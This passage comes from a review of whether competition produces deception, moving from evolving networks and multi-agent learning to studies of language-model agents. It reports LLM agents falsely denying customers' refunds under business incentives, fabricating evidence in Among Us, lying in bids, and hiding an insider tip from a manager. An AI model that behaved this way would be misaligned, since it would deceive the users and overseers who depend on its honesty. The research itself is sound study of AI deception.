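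Selection for more neurons was strongest when cooperation was rising from the level expected between strangers who meet only once. That is when a network gained most from telling cooperators and defectors apart. Networks evolved that resembled tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, except that they often tolerated two or more defections before retaliating. Once cooperation was widespread, networks that always cooperated could do well without the fitness penalty of extra neurons. Because these networks never retaliated, defectors then spread again, and the cycle restarted.

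Some of the invaders were "false cooperators", which cooperated at first and then defected. Nobody had programmed this strategy. It is functional deception, since the early cooperation misleads the opponent, but a network that receives only payoffs as input does not represent what its opponent expects.

McNally and colleagues also found an arms race. In the snowdrift game, selection for additional neurons grew stronger as more networks responded to their opponents' behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. Populations with more neurons cooperated somewhat less on average in that game, though they also reached greater extremes of cooperation.

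These results support the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis better than the 2006 model does, because the researchers did not decide in advance that a larger brain would win more contests. They did, however, choose games in which it helps to remember what a partner has done. It is also unclear how much of the arms race was due to deception. McNally and colleagues sorted the networks into four broad types, none of which separates false cooperators from the rest, and they say that no single strategy drove the race. One could test the role of deception by rerunning the simulation and removing every false cooperator as it appeared. If the networks grew just as large, the need to choose partners well would be enough to explain their growth.

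### Buyers who mislead sellers

None of the agents described so far has anything like a theory of mind. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) built agents that have one from the start, and examined what they do when each plans around the other's beliefs. Each agent calculates which action will bring it the most reward, given what it assumes about the other, rather than learning by trial and error.

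A buyer first walks to one of two fruits, an apple or an orange, and eats it. A seller sees which fruit the buyer chose and how far it walked, but does not know which fruit it prefers. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer buys one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

Suppose the buyer values the orange at 10 and the apple at 0, and that the orange is nine steps away and the apple one. A buyer that ignores the seller walks to the orange and gains 10 − 9 = 1. The seller reasons that nobody would walk nine steps for a fruit worth less than nine, and charges about 9 for the next orange. The buyer gains 1 again, for a total of 2. A buyer that foresees this reasoning eats the apple first and loses 1. The seller can infer very little from that choice, and charges about 5 for each fruit. The buyer then buys an orange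 for 5 and gains 5, for a total of 4.

Alon and colleagues built a series of agents, each of which assumes that the other is exactly one step less sophisticated than itself:

| Agent | What it assumes | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive buyer | Nothing about the seller | Takes the better fruit for the distance |
| Trusting seller | The buyer is naive | Charges more for the fruit the buyer took |
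| Strategic buyer | The seller is trusting | Sometimes takes the fruit it doesn't want |
| Sceptical seller | The buyer is strategic | Ignores the choice of a nearby fruit |
| More strategic buyer | The seller is sceptical | Finds little room for new tricks |

The strategic buyer's deception is level 2 by design, because it works by changing what the seller believes. Alon and colleagues built nested beliefs, flawless calculation and a conflict over price into the model, but they did not reward either agent for hiding or doubting anything. The deception and the scepticism emerged from agents that only maximised their own reward.

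Scepticism protects the seller less than one might expect. In the example, a sceptical seller is no longer misled by the buyer's visit to the apple, but it learns nothing from the visit and still charges about 5 for the orange. The buyer has to keep taking the apple, because walking to the orange would reveal its preference.

### Arms races between deceivers and detectors

For Humphrey's ratchet to work, each improvement in deception would have to create a need for better detection, and vice versa. Stefan Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) simulates societies in which some agents deceive and others investigate deception, both with varying depths of theory of mind, and successful strategies spread. This produced a cycle in which investigators had to reason one step deeper than deceivers to dominate them. In an earlier model, presented in *The evolution of deception* (2021) by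 Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, cooperation could recover from deception if the society investigated and regulated it.

The results for the buyers and sellers suggest that such a race may soon slow down. The first step of strategic thinking helped the buyer a great deal, but the last one in the table hardly changed its behaviour. Alon and colleagues caution that this may apply only to settings like theirs, where the sceptical seller leaves few openings. Each further step also multiplies the amount of calculation, and they cite an estimate that people reason about 1.6 steps deep on average.

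Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, argue that evolution could have stopped at a limited depth of reasoning even if deeper reasoning placed no extra demands on the body. In their simulations, sophisticated agents could not fully exploit simpler ones, and cooperation favoured shallower reasoning. These results challenge the idea that intelligence ratchets up without limit, and any claim that cooperation must produce ever better mind-readers.

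Too much suspicion can also be harmful. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes simulated agents that expect an honest partner to trick them, interpret its ordinary behaviour as a ploy, and lose out as a result.

A victim may not need deeper reasoning to defend itself. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, simulated a game in which a sender offers a receiver part of a sum of money in each of 12 rounds. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing for that round. The receiver thinks the sender is either selfish, and can be pushed into better offers by refusals, or makes offers at random and cannot be influenced. A more sophisticated sender begins with a generous offer that a selfish sender would be unlikely to make. Once the receiver concludes that the offers are random and accepts whatever comes, the sender offers very little.

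The receiver cannot work out what the sender is doing, because it has no concept of a sender that thinks about the receiver's beliefs. But it can notice that a long run of tiny offers is suspicious, since random offers should average half the money. When the researchers let receivers detect such mismatches and respond with a threat that made further exploitation unprofitable, the two sides shared the money more equally. Babblers that stop fleeing from an overused alarm call protect themselves in much the same way, without knowing that a drongo is trying to rob them.

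The trick also required the receiver to consider random senders possible. Otherwise, the sender could not have posed as one, though it might have found another disguise. The outcome of an arms race can therefore depend on which kinds of partner an agent expects to meet, as well as on how deeply it reasons.

Agents with a theory of mind do not have to deceive. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that infers what others are like from their behaviour and cooperates with those that seem to be like itself. In evolutionary simulations, this agent led to the emergence of cooperation. Its willingness to cooperate was built in, just as the conflict over price was built into the fruit game. Alon, Schulz and colleagues attribute the deception in that game to the combination of theory of mind and opposed interests.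 A buyer that wanted the seller to set the right price would have had good reason to walk straight to the orange.

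## Competition among artificial agents trained by reinforcement

Researchers built the buyers and sellers in the fruit game to reason about each other's beliefs. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, researchers instead put several agents, usually neural networks, in a shared environment, reward them for results such as winning, and let them learn their own tactics.

This allows an experiment that nobody can do with primates. Researchers can keep the learning method, network size and amount of practice the same, and vary only whether an agent trains alone, with agents that pose no threat, or with rivals that are also learning. If social competition builds general intelligence, agents trained with rivals should later do better than the others on tasks that involve no rivals. If it also favours deception, they should begin to mislead one another even though nobody rewards them for it. No study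 has made the whole comparison, but several have made part of it.

### Problems that agents create for one another

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses a variation on the board game Go to explain why the presence of other agents should matter. A player alone at the board tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and after that there is nothing left to learn. When an opponent also places stones, the game can occupy people for thousands of years.

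In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks that a researcher arranges to help an agent learn. In an autocurriculum, the agents create the tasks themselves, because each time one improves, the others face a new problem. Leibo and colleagues cite Humphrey's ratchet as an example from human evolution. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues include "Machiavellian selection" among the processes they think could help artificial agents keep innovating.

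Both papers give reasons to doubt that competition alone is enough to produce lasting innovation. An autocurriculum can cycle through the same strategies, as when two players of rock-paper-scissors keep switching to beat each other's latest habit. Programmers often guard against this by training an agent against its older versions as well as its newest one. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add that in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, skilled agents end up with a small set of strategies that beat one another in a cycle. They expect lasting innovation only in richer settings, such as groups whose members cooperate selectively and have to detect cheats. Primate groups fit this description, but most of the experiments have used two opposing sides.

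### Hide-and-seek

The best-known experiment is the one that Bowen Baker and his colleagues at OpenAI described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Small teams of hiders and seekers played in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps that they could move or lock in place. The hiders gained a point for each moment when all of them were out of the seekers' sight and lost one whenever any of them was visible. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Nobody rewarded either team for using the objects, but six stages of play followed:

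| Stage | New tactic | Games played by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build a shelter out of boxes and lock it | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use a ramp to climb into the shelter | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps far away before hiding | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
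| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes as well | Later still |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The seekers could ride boxes only because a quirk in the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on a box and gripping it.

This is a small-scale version of Humphrey's ratchet, but it contains no clear case of deception. A hider in a locked shelter blocks the seekers' view without giving them a false idea of where it is. The experiment also provides little evidence about perspective taking, because the reward depended directly on who was in view, so an agent could learn to stay behind boxes from reward alone.

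To find out whether the agents had learned anything more general, the researchers retrained them on five other tasks, which tested abilities such as counting objects, remembering where things were and building. They compared the results with those of agents that had no earlier training and agents that had been rewarded for exploring. Despite hundreds of millions of games of training, the hide-and-seek agents did only slightly better on three of the tasks, and the results on the other two were mixed. Baker and his colleagues suspected that the agents had carried over a useful way of representing the scene, but that their skills were harder to reuse. They also thought that this arena would probably not produce further stages, because it offered only a limited range of strategies.

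### Do rivals improve general ability?

Competition can force agents to learn even when none of them outwits another. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2019), agents play young clams that swim until they choose a place to settle and feed. An agent learning alone soon settles immediately, because each step spent swimming reduces the food it gets, so it never discovers the richer feeding places farther away. The researchers made successful groups grow. Clams that touch one another cannot feed, so crowding makes settling immediately less rewarding and pushes agents to explore. This competition for space would work just as well among animals that ignored one another's tactics.

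More recent studies have used language models, which have many abilities before the contests begin. *SPIRAL* (2025) reports that models improved at general reasoning after playing zero-sum games against themselves, while training against a fixed opponent failed. This is one of the comparisons needed to test the hypothesis, because it varies whether the rival keeps learning. The games were tic-tac-toe, a very small version of poker, and a simple negotiation.

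A follow-up, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, makes it possible to compare competition with teaching. The researchers used a language model to write 26 more games. They first trained smaller models to copy how a larger one reasoned while playing against itself, and then had the smaller models play against themselves. Other models copied the same teacher's reasoning on problems that were not games. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning tests, in per cent:

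| Model | At first | After copying the teacher's games | After self-play as well | After copying non-game reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 | 67.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 53.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 61.8 |

Most of the gain came from copying the teacher. Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points, and the Mistral model would have scored higher without the games. The teacher's own games were also contests, but its written reasoning seems to have mattered more than its moves. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept the moves, the smallest model's score fell to 28.8, well below its starting score. Even the small gain from self-play may not be due to competition, because the researchers did not give any model the same amount of reinforcement learning on problems without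 an opponent.

*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) describes a world a little more like a primate's. In Multi-Agent Craftax, which resembles the video game Minecraft, four agents must find food and water, survive attacks and make tools. They earn rewards for up to 22 achievements, from eating a cow to mining a diamond.

When the researchers added competition, the agents completed fewer achievements and kept farther apart. However, agents received a reward for attacking others and a smaller penalty for being attacked, so they could gain reward by fighting instead of working towards achievements. Scarce food would have been a fairer test because agents would have had to compete for something they needed. Rewarding the four agents for their combined achievements also lowered performance, probably because each agent had more difficulty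 learning which of its own acts had helped.

Tomasello's group would expect more from learning than from fighting, but the agents gained nothing from existing social learning methods either. Ye and colleagues put a new agent in the world with a trained expert. The new agent averaged 14.4 achievements when it could see the expert and 15.4 when the expert was present but invisible, a difference well within the margin of error. Giving agents the extra task of predicting what others would do next raised the average with a visible expert only to 15.4. The expert itself averaged only 15.8, so a newcomer had little to gain by copying it. Harder tasks, at which the expert was far ahead, would show more clearly whether the methods fail.

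The agents did benefit from one another by using crafting tables that others had built. An agent that needed a table used another agent's more than 90% of the time, although picking tables at random would give about 75%. Using a table that happens to be there requires no understanding of other agents. Agents in company were also somewhat more likely than a lone agent to reach the harder achievements.

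### A reward for hiding one's role

Unlike these studies, *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) was designed to produce deception. It uses a game in which players have reason to conceal their team. Four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. A red soldier tries to find the general and shoot him. A green lumberjack collects wood and has no stake in the fight. The players see only a few squares around them and cannot talk, and only the red soldier can see which team another player is on.

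The researchers trained one set of agents on the game's ordinary rewards. In another set, red also received a bonus for acts that should make other players less likely to think it was red:

bonus = −log(ρ), where ρ = (chance that a red player would do this) / (chance that any player would do this)

The second chance is an average over the three teams, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each team is. The observer should multiply its suspicion that the player is red by ρ, so red receives a reward when ρ is below 1 and a penalty when ρ is above 1.

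For example, a blue player who knows only the size of each team should begin with a 20% suspicion that any given player is red, since one of the other five is. With some invented figures for how each team behaves, two of red's possible acts would work out as follows:

| Red's act | Chance for a red, green or blue player | Average | ρ | Suspicion afterwards | Bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
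| Goes to a tree | 10%, 80%, 10% | 24% | 0.42 | 8% | +0.88 |
| Shoots towards the general | 50%, 5%, 5% | 14% | 3.57 | 71% | −1.27 |

The calculation depends on what the observer thinks red knows. If blue does not realise that red has seen the general, a shot towards the general reveals much less.

This looks like level 2 because the bonus depends on what blue believes, but it may be level 1. The part of the program that estimated blue's beliefs ran only during training. Red did not have to think about those beliefs to earn the bonus, and may simply have learned which acts tended to bring one in which situations.

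The bonus confused blue players, who assigned an average probability of 0.62 to other players' true roles, compared with 0.71 when red had no bonus. A blue player that ignored everything it saw and relied on the team sizes would have assigned 0.66. Yet red's average score improved only from −8.7 to −7.2, on a scale from −10 to 10, so it still lost more than four games in five. Aitchison and colleagues had kept the bonus fairly small so that it would not distract red from winning, and a larger one might have changed the score more, in either direction.

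Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. The researchers suggest that deception was less useful than they had expected, or that useful deception was too hard to discover. The small improvement in red's score supports the first explanation, though red may also have needed a long sequence of misleading acts before any of them brought a reward.

The green player became more deceptive during training, although it received no reward for deception. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to pose as green, which made blue hostile to green players and forced green to hide its role. If so, green should have stayed honest in games where red had no bonus and so no habit of posing. Green had no opponent to beat, so it may have needed to hide its role only to be left alone.

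An agent that earns a bonus for misleading others shows that such behaviour can be learned, as Woodruff and Premack's chimpanzees did when they pointed to the wrong container. Evidence that competition itself leads to deception would require agents to deceive when they are rewarded only for winning, which the red player in this game did not do.

### Made-up evidence in Among Us

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu, Xia and Sadigh, 2025) uses a version of Among Us, a game in which the players can talk. Four crewmates do tasks while an imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the players discuss who did it and vote to eject a suspect.

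During the discussion, the program repeatedly prompted the crewmates for their votes. A crewmate earned a reward if its message raised the probability that the other crewmates assigned to the real imposter. If that probability rose from 30% to 50% for each of three crewmates, the speaker gained 0.6. The researchers reversed this reward for imposters, so the training itself rewarded them for deception. Imposters learned to accuse someone else in the same style the crewmates used.

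More surprisingly, the crewmates sometimes made up evidence against the imposter, even though their reward depended on moving others towards the truth. They had no reason to prefer real evidence, because an invented sighting earned the same reward if it persuaded the others. The researchers neither asked for nor wanted this functional deception, and they warn that it could be dangerous outside the game.

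Competition may explain little of this behaviour, however. The agents were language models that had learned from human writing, which contains many false accusations, and imposters without reinforcement training already shifted the blame to some extent. The crewmates' share of wins also levelled off at between 51% and 56% after only a few rounds of training against improved imposters.

### Did Cicero deceive?

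In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an agent that plays the board game Diplomacy at a human level. In the game, seven players compete for control of Europe, negotiating in private before moving simultaneously. Players need allies to do well for long, but any ally may break a promise. Diplomacy resembles the primate politics that de Waal described much more closely than hide-and-seek does.

Meta's researchers said that Cicero was largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Peter Park and his colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023). In one of their examples, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany on a move against England. It then offered to defend England and told Germany that England believed the offer. In another, after being offline for ten minutes, Cicero told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

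The second example is false but looks like an imitation of human small talk. The first is harder to dismiss, because Cicero had discussed the attack before it made the promise. Broken promises in general are weaker evidence of deception, because Cicero recalculated its moves during negotiations and could make an offer that matched its current plan, then find a better one. Researchers could check whether a promise contradicted Cicero's plan when it was sent, which they cannot do with a chimpanzee, because the program based its messages on intended moves it had calculated.

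Even a clear lie by Cicero would be weak evidence that competition teaches deception. As Sarkar and colleagues explain, Cicero learned to choose moves, but not to write messages, by reinforcement. It learned to write messages from human games, in which people lie. Its lies could therefore come from imitating human players, even if reinforcement helped choose the moves those lies served.

The same survey describes MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which agents trained by reinforcement were the best at reaching their goals and also behaved unethically most often. These agents did not compete against other learning agents. They chose from a list of actions that included deceptive ones, so the result shows that reward can make an agent choose deception when someone else has supplied it as an option.

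### How far the comparison with evolution goes

Trained agents provide good evidence that competition can produce increasingly elaborate tactics that no one planned. The evidence that it makes agents more capable in general is much weaker. Training on hide-and-seek helped a little with some other tasks, and self-play added at most a few points to what language models had learned from a teacher. In Craftax, competition made agents perform worse. Agents can also do well without rivals. Ye and colleagues mention one that completed about 90% of the achievements in the single-player version of Craftax after a billion steps.

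The failures are weak evidence against the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, because a learning method may be too crude to benefit from company that would benefit a monkey. Since any failure can be explained this way, while a success supports the hypothesis a little, the test is rather one-sided.

Training time is also difficult to compare. A monkey that had 20 contests a day for 20 years would have about 146,000 in total. The seekers played about 2,600 times as many games before they rode a box, whereas Byrne thinks primates can pick up a new tactic in very few trials. It may be fairer to compare training with evolution, which had millions of years to produce an animal that learns so fast. But evolution shapes an animal's ability to learn, and the animal then uses that ability to find tactics. In hide-and-seek, a single training process had to do both, so new tactics do not show that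 the agents had become better at learning.

Each agent's network also stayed the same size throughout training, and a larger one would not have required the agent to find more food. The small evolving networks described earlier were penalized for each neuron, so they are a better model of why larger brains evolved, although they played far simpler games.

Hide-and-seek agents differ most from primates in their social life. A hider never has to live with a seeker that caught it earlier, and it cannot change sides, earn a bad reputation or make up after a fight. The hypothesis is about animals that do all of these with the same few companions for years. A closer imitation would keep a population of agents together long enough for its members to know one another, and give them tasks that none could do alone. A second population would face equally varied problems but have no rivals. If the first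 population then learned unfamiliar solitary tasks in fewer attempts than the second, that would support Humphrey's argument in a way that hide-and-seek could not.

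## Lying by language-model agents in games and negotiations

Agents trained from scratch in competition have to discover deception for themselves, whereas a language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, including fraud cases, spy novels and advice on bluffing at poker. Developers then train it to be helpful and, usually, honest. If it later misleads an opponent, competition may have given it a reason to, but it may well have learned how from human writing.

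Language models are easier to test than animals in some ways. Researchers can question a model about the facts before putting it in a situation that rewards lying, and can rerun the situation with one sentence changed. If they run the model on their own computers, they can also measure the probability it assigns to each possible answer before it gives one.

### Lying with and without instructions

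A model that lies when told to can lie but may not be inclined to, a distinction that also matters for children. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates ability from inclination with a test called KnownLieBench. One language model plays a customer-service agent, and another plays a customer who may be owed something, such as a refund. The agent can look up the customer's record and the relevant rule, which comes from a real law or company policy. Before the conversation, the researchers ask the agent's model a neutral question about whether the customer is owed anything. They score only conversations in which the customer is owed something and the model answered correctly, so a false denial is unlikely to be an honest mistake.

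In the uninstructed version, the agent's private instructions give it a business reason to prefer another outcome, such as keeping the money in the company, but do not mention lying. In the instructed version, the private instructions tell it to deny the entitlement and make up an explanation. Another model, GPT-5.1, decides whether the agent made a false claim. GPT-5.1 has to quote the claim, and a program checks that the agent said it.

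The table shows how often six of the 18 models lied to customers who distrusted the agent from the start, in per cent of conversations:

| Model | Business incentive only | Told to lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 88 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 3 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |

Across all 18 models, the average rate of lying was about 24% when agents had only an incentive to lie and 69% when they were instructed to. The instruction may not account for the whole difference, because the instructed version also gave the agent a deceptive role and worked examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro lied about equally often when instructed, but of the two, only DeepSeek often lied with an incentive alone. The zeros for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may reflect refusals rather than an inability to lie.

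The agents lied about as often to trusting customers as to suspicious ones, although trusting customers were much easier to fool. Among the 11 models that lied most without being told to, about 18% of these lies succeeded with suspicious customers and 58% with trusting ones. An agent that adjusted its lies to what the customer was likely to believe might have lied less to a customer who kept checking. But the agents could judge how trusting a customer was only from the conversation.

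In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), twenty copies of GPT-5-mini played a game in which each built up industry and an army while using up a shared environment. Each turn, an agent could attack one of its neighbours, of which it had about five, and it announced which neighbour, if any, it would attack on the next turn. The researchers counted an announcement as a lie if the agent then did something else.

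By this measure, 44% of announcements were false when the instructions did not give permission to lie, and 65% were false when they did. Most of the increase came from agents announcing one target and attacking another, which accounted for 17% of announcements without permission and 34% with it. Agents hardly ever promised peace and then attacked. The Singaporean children in the hiding game, by contrast, lied less when they had permission.

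The 44% is weak evidence of deception, because an agent may have meant what it said and then changed its mind, as Cicero may have done in Diplomacy. An agent that named one of five neighbours at random, and attacked one at random on the next turn, would make a false announcement four times out of five without trying to mislead anyone. The rise to 65% is better evidence, since permission to lie should not make plans change more often. It may, however, make agents less careful to keep their word. Asking each agent for its private plan when it makes the announcement would help separate lies from changes of plan.

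*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) covers 1,100 games of Among Us between copies of Llama 3.2, an older model. The researchers had another model sort the players' statements by type of deception. It labelled 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk that misleads, and only 2.2% as outright falsehoods. Equivocation was more common in games where the players ejected more suspects, but it did not help imposters win. It was the most common label for both imposters and crewmates. Crewmates have much less to hide, so some of this vagueness may just be the model's usual style.

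### Keeping track of what others know

Language models do well on written false-belief tests, but versions of these tests appear in their training text. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) therefore designed a test in which models must act on what others know. The test draws partly on Hare's experiments with chimpanzees.

The model plays a text game with a teammate against two opponents. It reads a description of people entering and leaving a room while others move objects between containers. The model can then tell another player something, ask a question, or pass. Afterward, one player has to name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Telling and asking each carry a half-point penalty, so telling the teammate where an object is makes sense only if the teammate is wrong about it, and asking makes sense only if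 the model may have missed something.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act without writing out their reasoning, those released before mid-2025 did no better than chance. Several later ones matched ten human volunteers at judging what other players knew, but none did much better than chance at recognising that things might have changed while they themselves were out of the room. When the models could write out their reasoning first, even older ones did well at judging what others knew, and the best were nearly perfect at everything.

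The later models' success does not seem to come from simply reacting to particular words. When models answered without written reasoning, adding irrelevant events to the story made little difference, but adding more changes in what a teammate knew or believed made them do worse, as one would expect if they were tracking the teammate's beliefs. In a separate check, six models answered a standard question about a teammate's false belief correctly 99.7% of the time, yet models that could answer it often failed to act on the answer. Earlier reports of human-level scores on such questions may therefore have overstated what the models could do.

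The game also tests deception, because its rules allow players to lie. If an opponent is about to answer correctly, a lie loses half a point but may deny the other team a whole one. If the opponent is already mistaken, lying loses the half point without any benefit. The most advanced models, when they could reason in writing, tended to lie in the first situation and pass in the second. This fits level 2, because the choice depends on what the opponent believes. Belle's detours would have been better evidence if they had similarly depended on what Rock knew.

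Models that reasoned in writing were also more inclined to lie, including when lying did not help them. However, the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models that Ackerman tested lied less than their predecessors, even though newer models generally did better on the test. Ackerman suggests that they may lie less because of developers' efforts to shape their character. If so, later training can make a model less inclined to deceive without making it worse at understanding others.

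In a game that lasts many rounds, a deceiver can also learn about particular opponents. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play 100 hands of poker together, and repeated this 20 times. In half of the sessions, each player could keep notes from one hand to the next. In half of each group, the players also received strategy advice. The researchers distinguished ordinary bluffs, which take no account of who the opponent is, from bluffs based on a prediction that this opponent would fold:

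| Condition | Hands with an ordinary bluff | Hands with a bluff based on the opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes and advice | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Notes only | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| Advice only | 14.0% | 0% |
| Neither | 19.8% | 0% |

For example, one player noted that an opponent named Doyle tended to fold when someone bet aggressively late in a hand. It later raised three times with weak cards and made Doyle fold.

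Players without memory may have scored zero partly because the researchers forbade them to write files, the main place where predictions about opponents would appear. A fairer comparison would let these players write notes but erase them after each hand. Only 55% of the notes by players with memory were right about how an opponent differed from the rest of the table, which is no better than chance, although these players did write more emphatic notes about opponents that really were unusual.

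Much of this deception may also require only level 1. "Doyle folds when someone bets aggressively" is a rule about behaviour, of the kind Penn and Povinelli thought chimpanzees might use. But some notes mentioned what an opponent thought, such as "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through" (a tight player seldom bets without good cards). A player that chose its bluffs on this basis would be taking its opponent's beliefs into account, though it could have borrowed the phrase from the many poker guides in its training text.

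### Bidders that revise their own instructions

The poker players and customer-service agents were not trained further during these games. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied a simple form of adaptation, in which agents rewrite their own instructions after seeing how a contest went. Two agents bid for a contract, each with a private description of its abilities, costs and timetable. GPT-4o plays the client, who sees only the bids. A second copy of GPT-4o compares the bids with the private descriptions and lists the false claims.

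The table gives the results for 50 contracts before and after a single revision. Nobody had told these agents that they could lie, or that they should aim for either honesty or deception when revising:

| Model | Bids won | Sessions with a falsehood | Turns with a falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |
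| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |

Every model lied in more than four-fifths of sessions before it had adapted to anything, and the revision then made lying more frequent within a session. These results count against Ying and colleagues' conclusion that deception emerges spontaneously when agents adapt to competition.

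It is also unclear how much the extra lies helped, because the agents may have won more bids by learning to present themselves better. When the researchers encouraged honesty during the revision, Gemini won every bid, but the auditor still counted more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four after an unguided revision. Ying and colleagues interpret this as a sign that honesty takes more rhetorical effort, but by their own definition the figure is a count of falsehoods, so the comparison does not show what an honest bidder could achieve. Removing false claims from the bids before the client saw them would show whether the revised agents still won more often.

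Training can also favour deception when there is no opponent. Li, Liu and colleagues found in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) that rewarding agents only for task success generally made them more deceptive when raters saw only part of the work.

### False statements without deception

Most of these studies infer deception from what a model said or did. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates why this is risky with a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system will trade and not admit it, which looks like a cover-up. But neither the trade nor what anyone would believe influenced its report.

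Chance also affects a language model's output. A model gives every possible next word a score, and a program usually picks one at random, with higher-scoring words more likely. Shkolnikov asked two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, yes-or-no questions about an equipment log they had just been shown. Sometimes the program picked the false answer even though the model had scored the true one higher. The program's settings ruled out the false answer in most cases, but where they did not, about one answer in five was false. A single lie in a transcript may therefore result only from chance.

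A model's account of its earlier state can be equally misleading. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. The text and the model's internal state were identical in every run up to the question, so the model could not have settled on a particular option. When the instructions named a secret choice, the models reported it almost every time.

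This is a reason for caution about KnownLieBench. Its neutral question shows that a model can work out what a customer is owed, but not that this knowledge affected its later denial of the claim. The researchers looked for such knowledge inside two models, using 16 separate scenarios. In Qwen 3.5, before the model began its answer, they could detect information about whether the customer was entitled. They do not claim that this information was a belief or that it caused the false answer.

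To test whether misleading someone affects a model's preference, Shkolnikov adapted an earlier experiment on insider trading. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that has bought shares after receiving a secret tip about a merger. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it had inside information. Amy already knows about the tip in only one of the experiment's two versions. Even when the answer could not affect Alpha's profits, Gemma and Qwen leaned more towards concealing the tip if Amy was unaware of it, by 33 and 13 percentage points respectively.

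So the preference depended partly on whether a denial could mislead Amy. But these averages combine very different results for positively and negatively worded questions. The differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive wording, but 8 and 1 with negative wording. A model with a settled aim of keeping the truth from Amy should not be so sensitive to how she phrases the question.

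Shkolnikov's last experiment tested where the tactic came from. Some models were told only that their goal was to keep the profits and that admitting the tip would forfeit them. Others were also told to attribute the trade to public analysis. Supplying this lie as well as the motive raised the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Models that concealed the tip without being given the tactic could still have learned to do so from their training text.

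### Comparison with the animal tests

Several of these tests have counterparts in the research on animals:

| Simpler explanation | Test on language models | Nearest test on animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The act was a coincidence | Measure which answer the model favoured before the random draw | Count how often the animal does the same thing with nothing to gain |
| The act had nothing to do with what the other knew | Change whether Amy knows about the tip | Change whether the dominant chimpanzee saw the fruit hidden |
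| The deceiver had learned the tactic beforehand | Supply a motive with or without a tactic | Compare jays that have stolen food with jays that have not |

Researchers can test for coincidence better in language models than in primates. Whiten and Byrne could only propose estimating how often a baboon grooms a male's chin, while Shkolnikov could read the model's preference directly.

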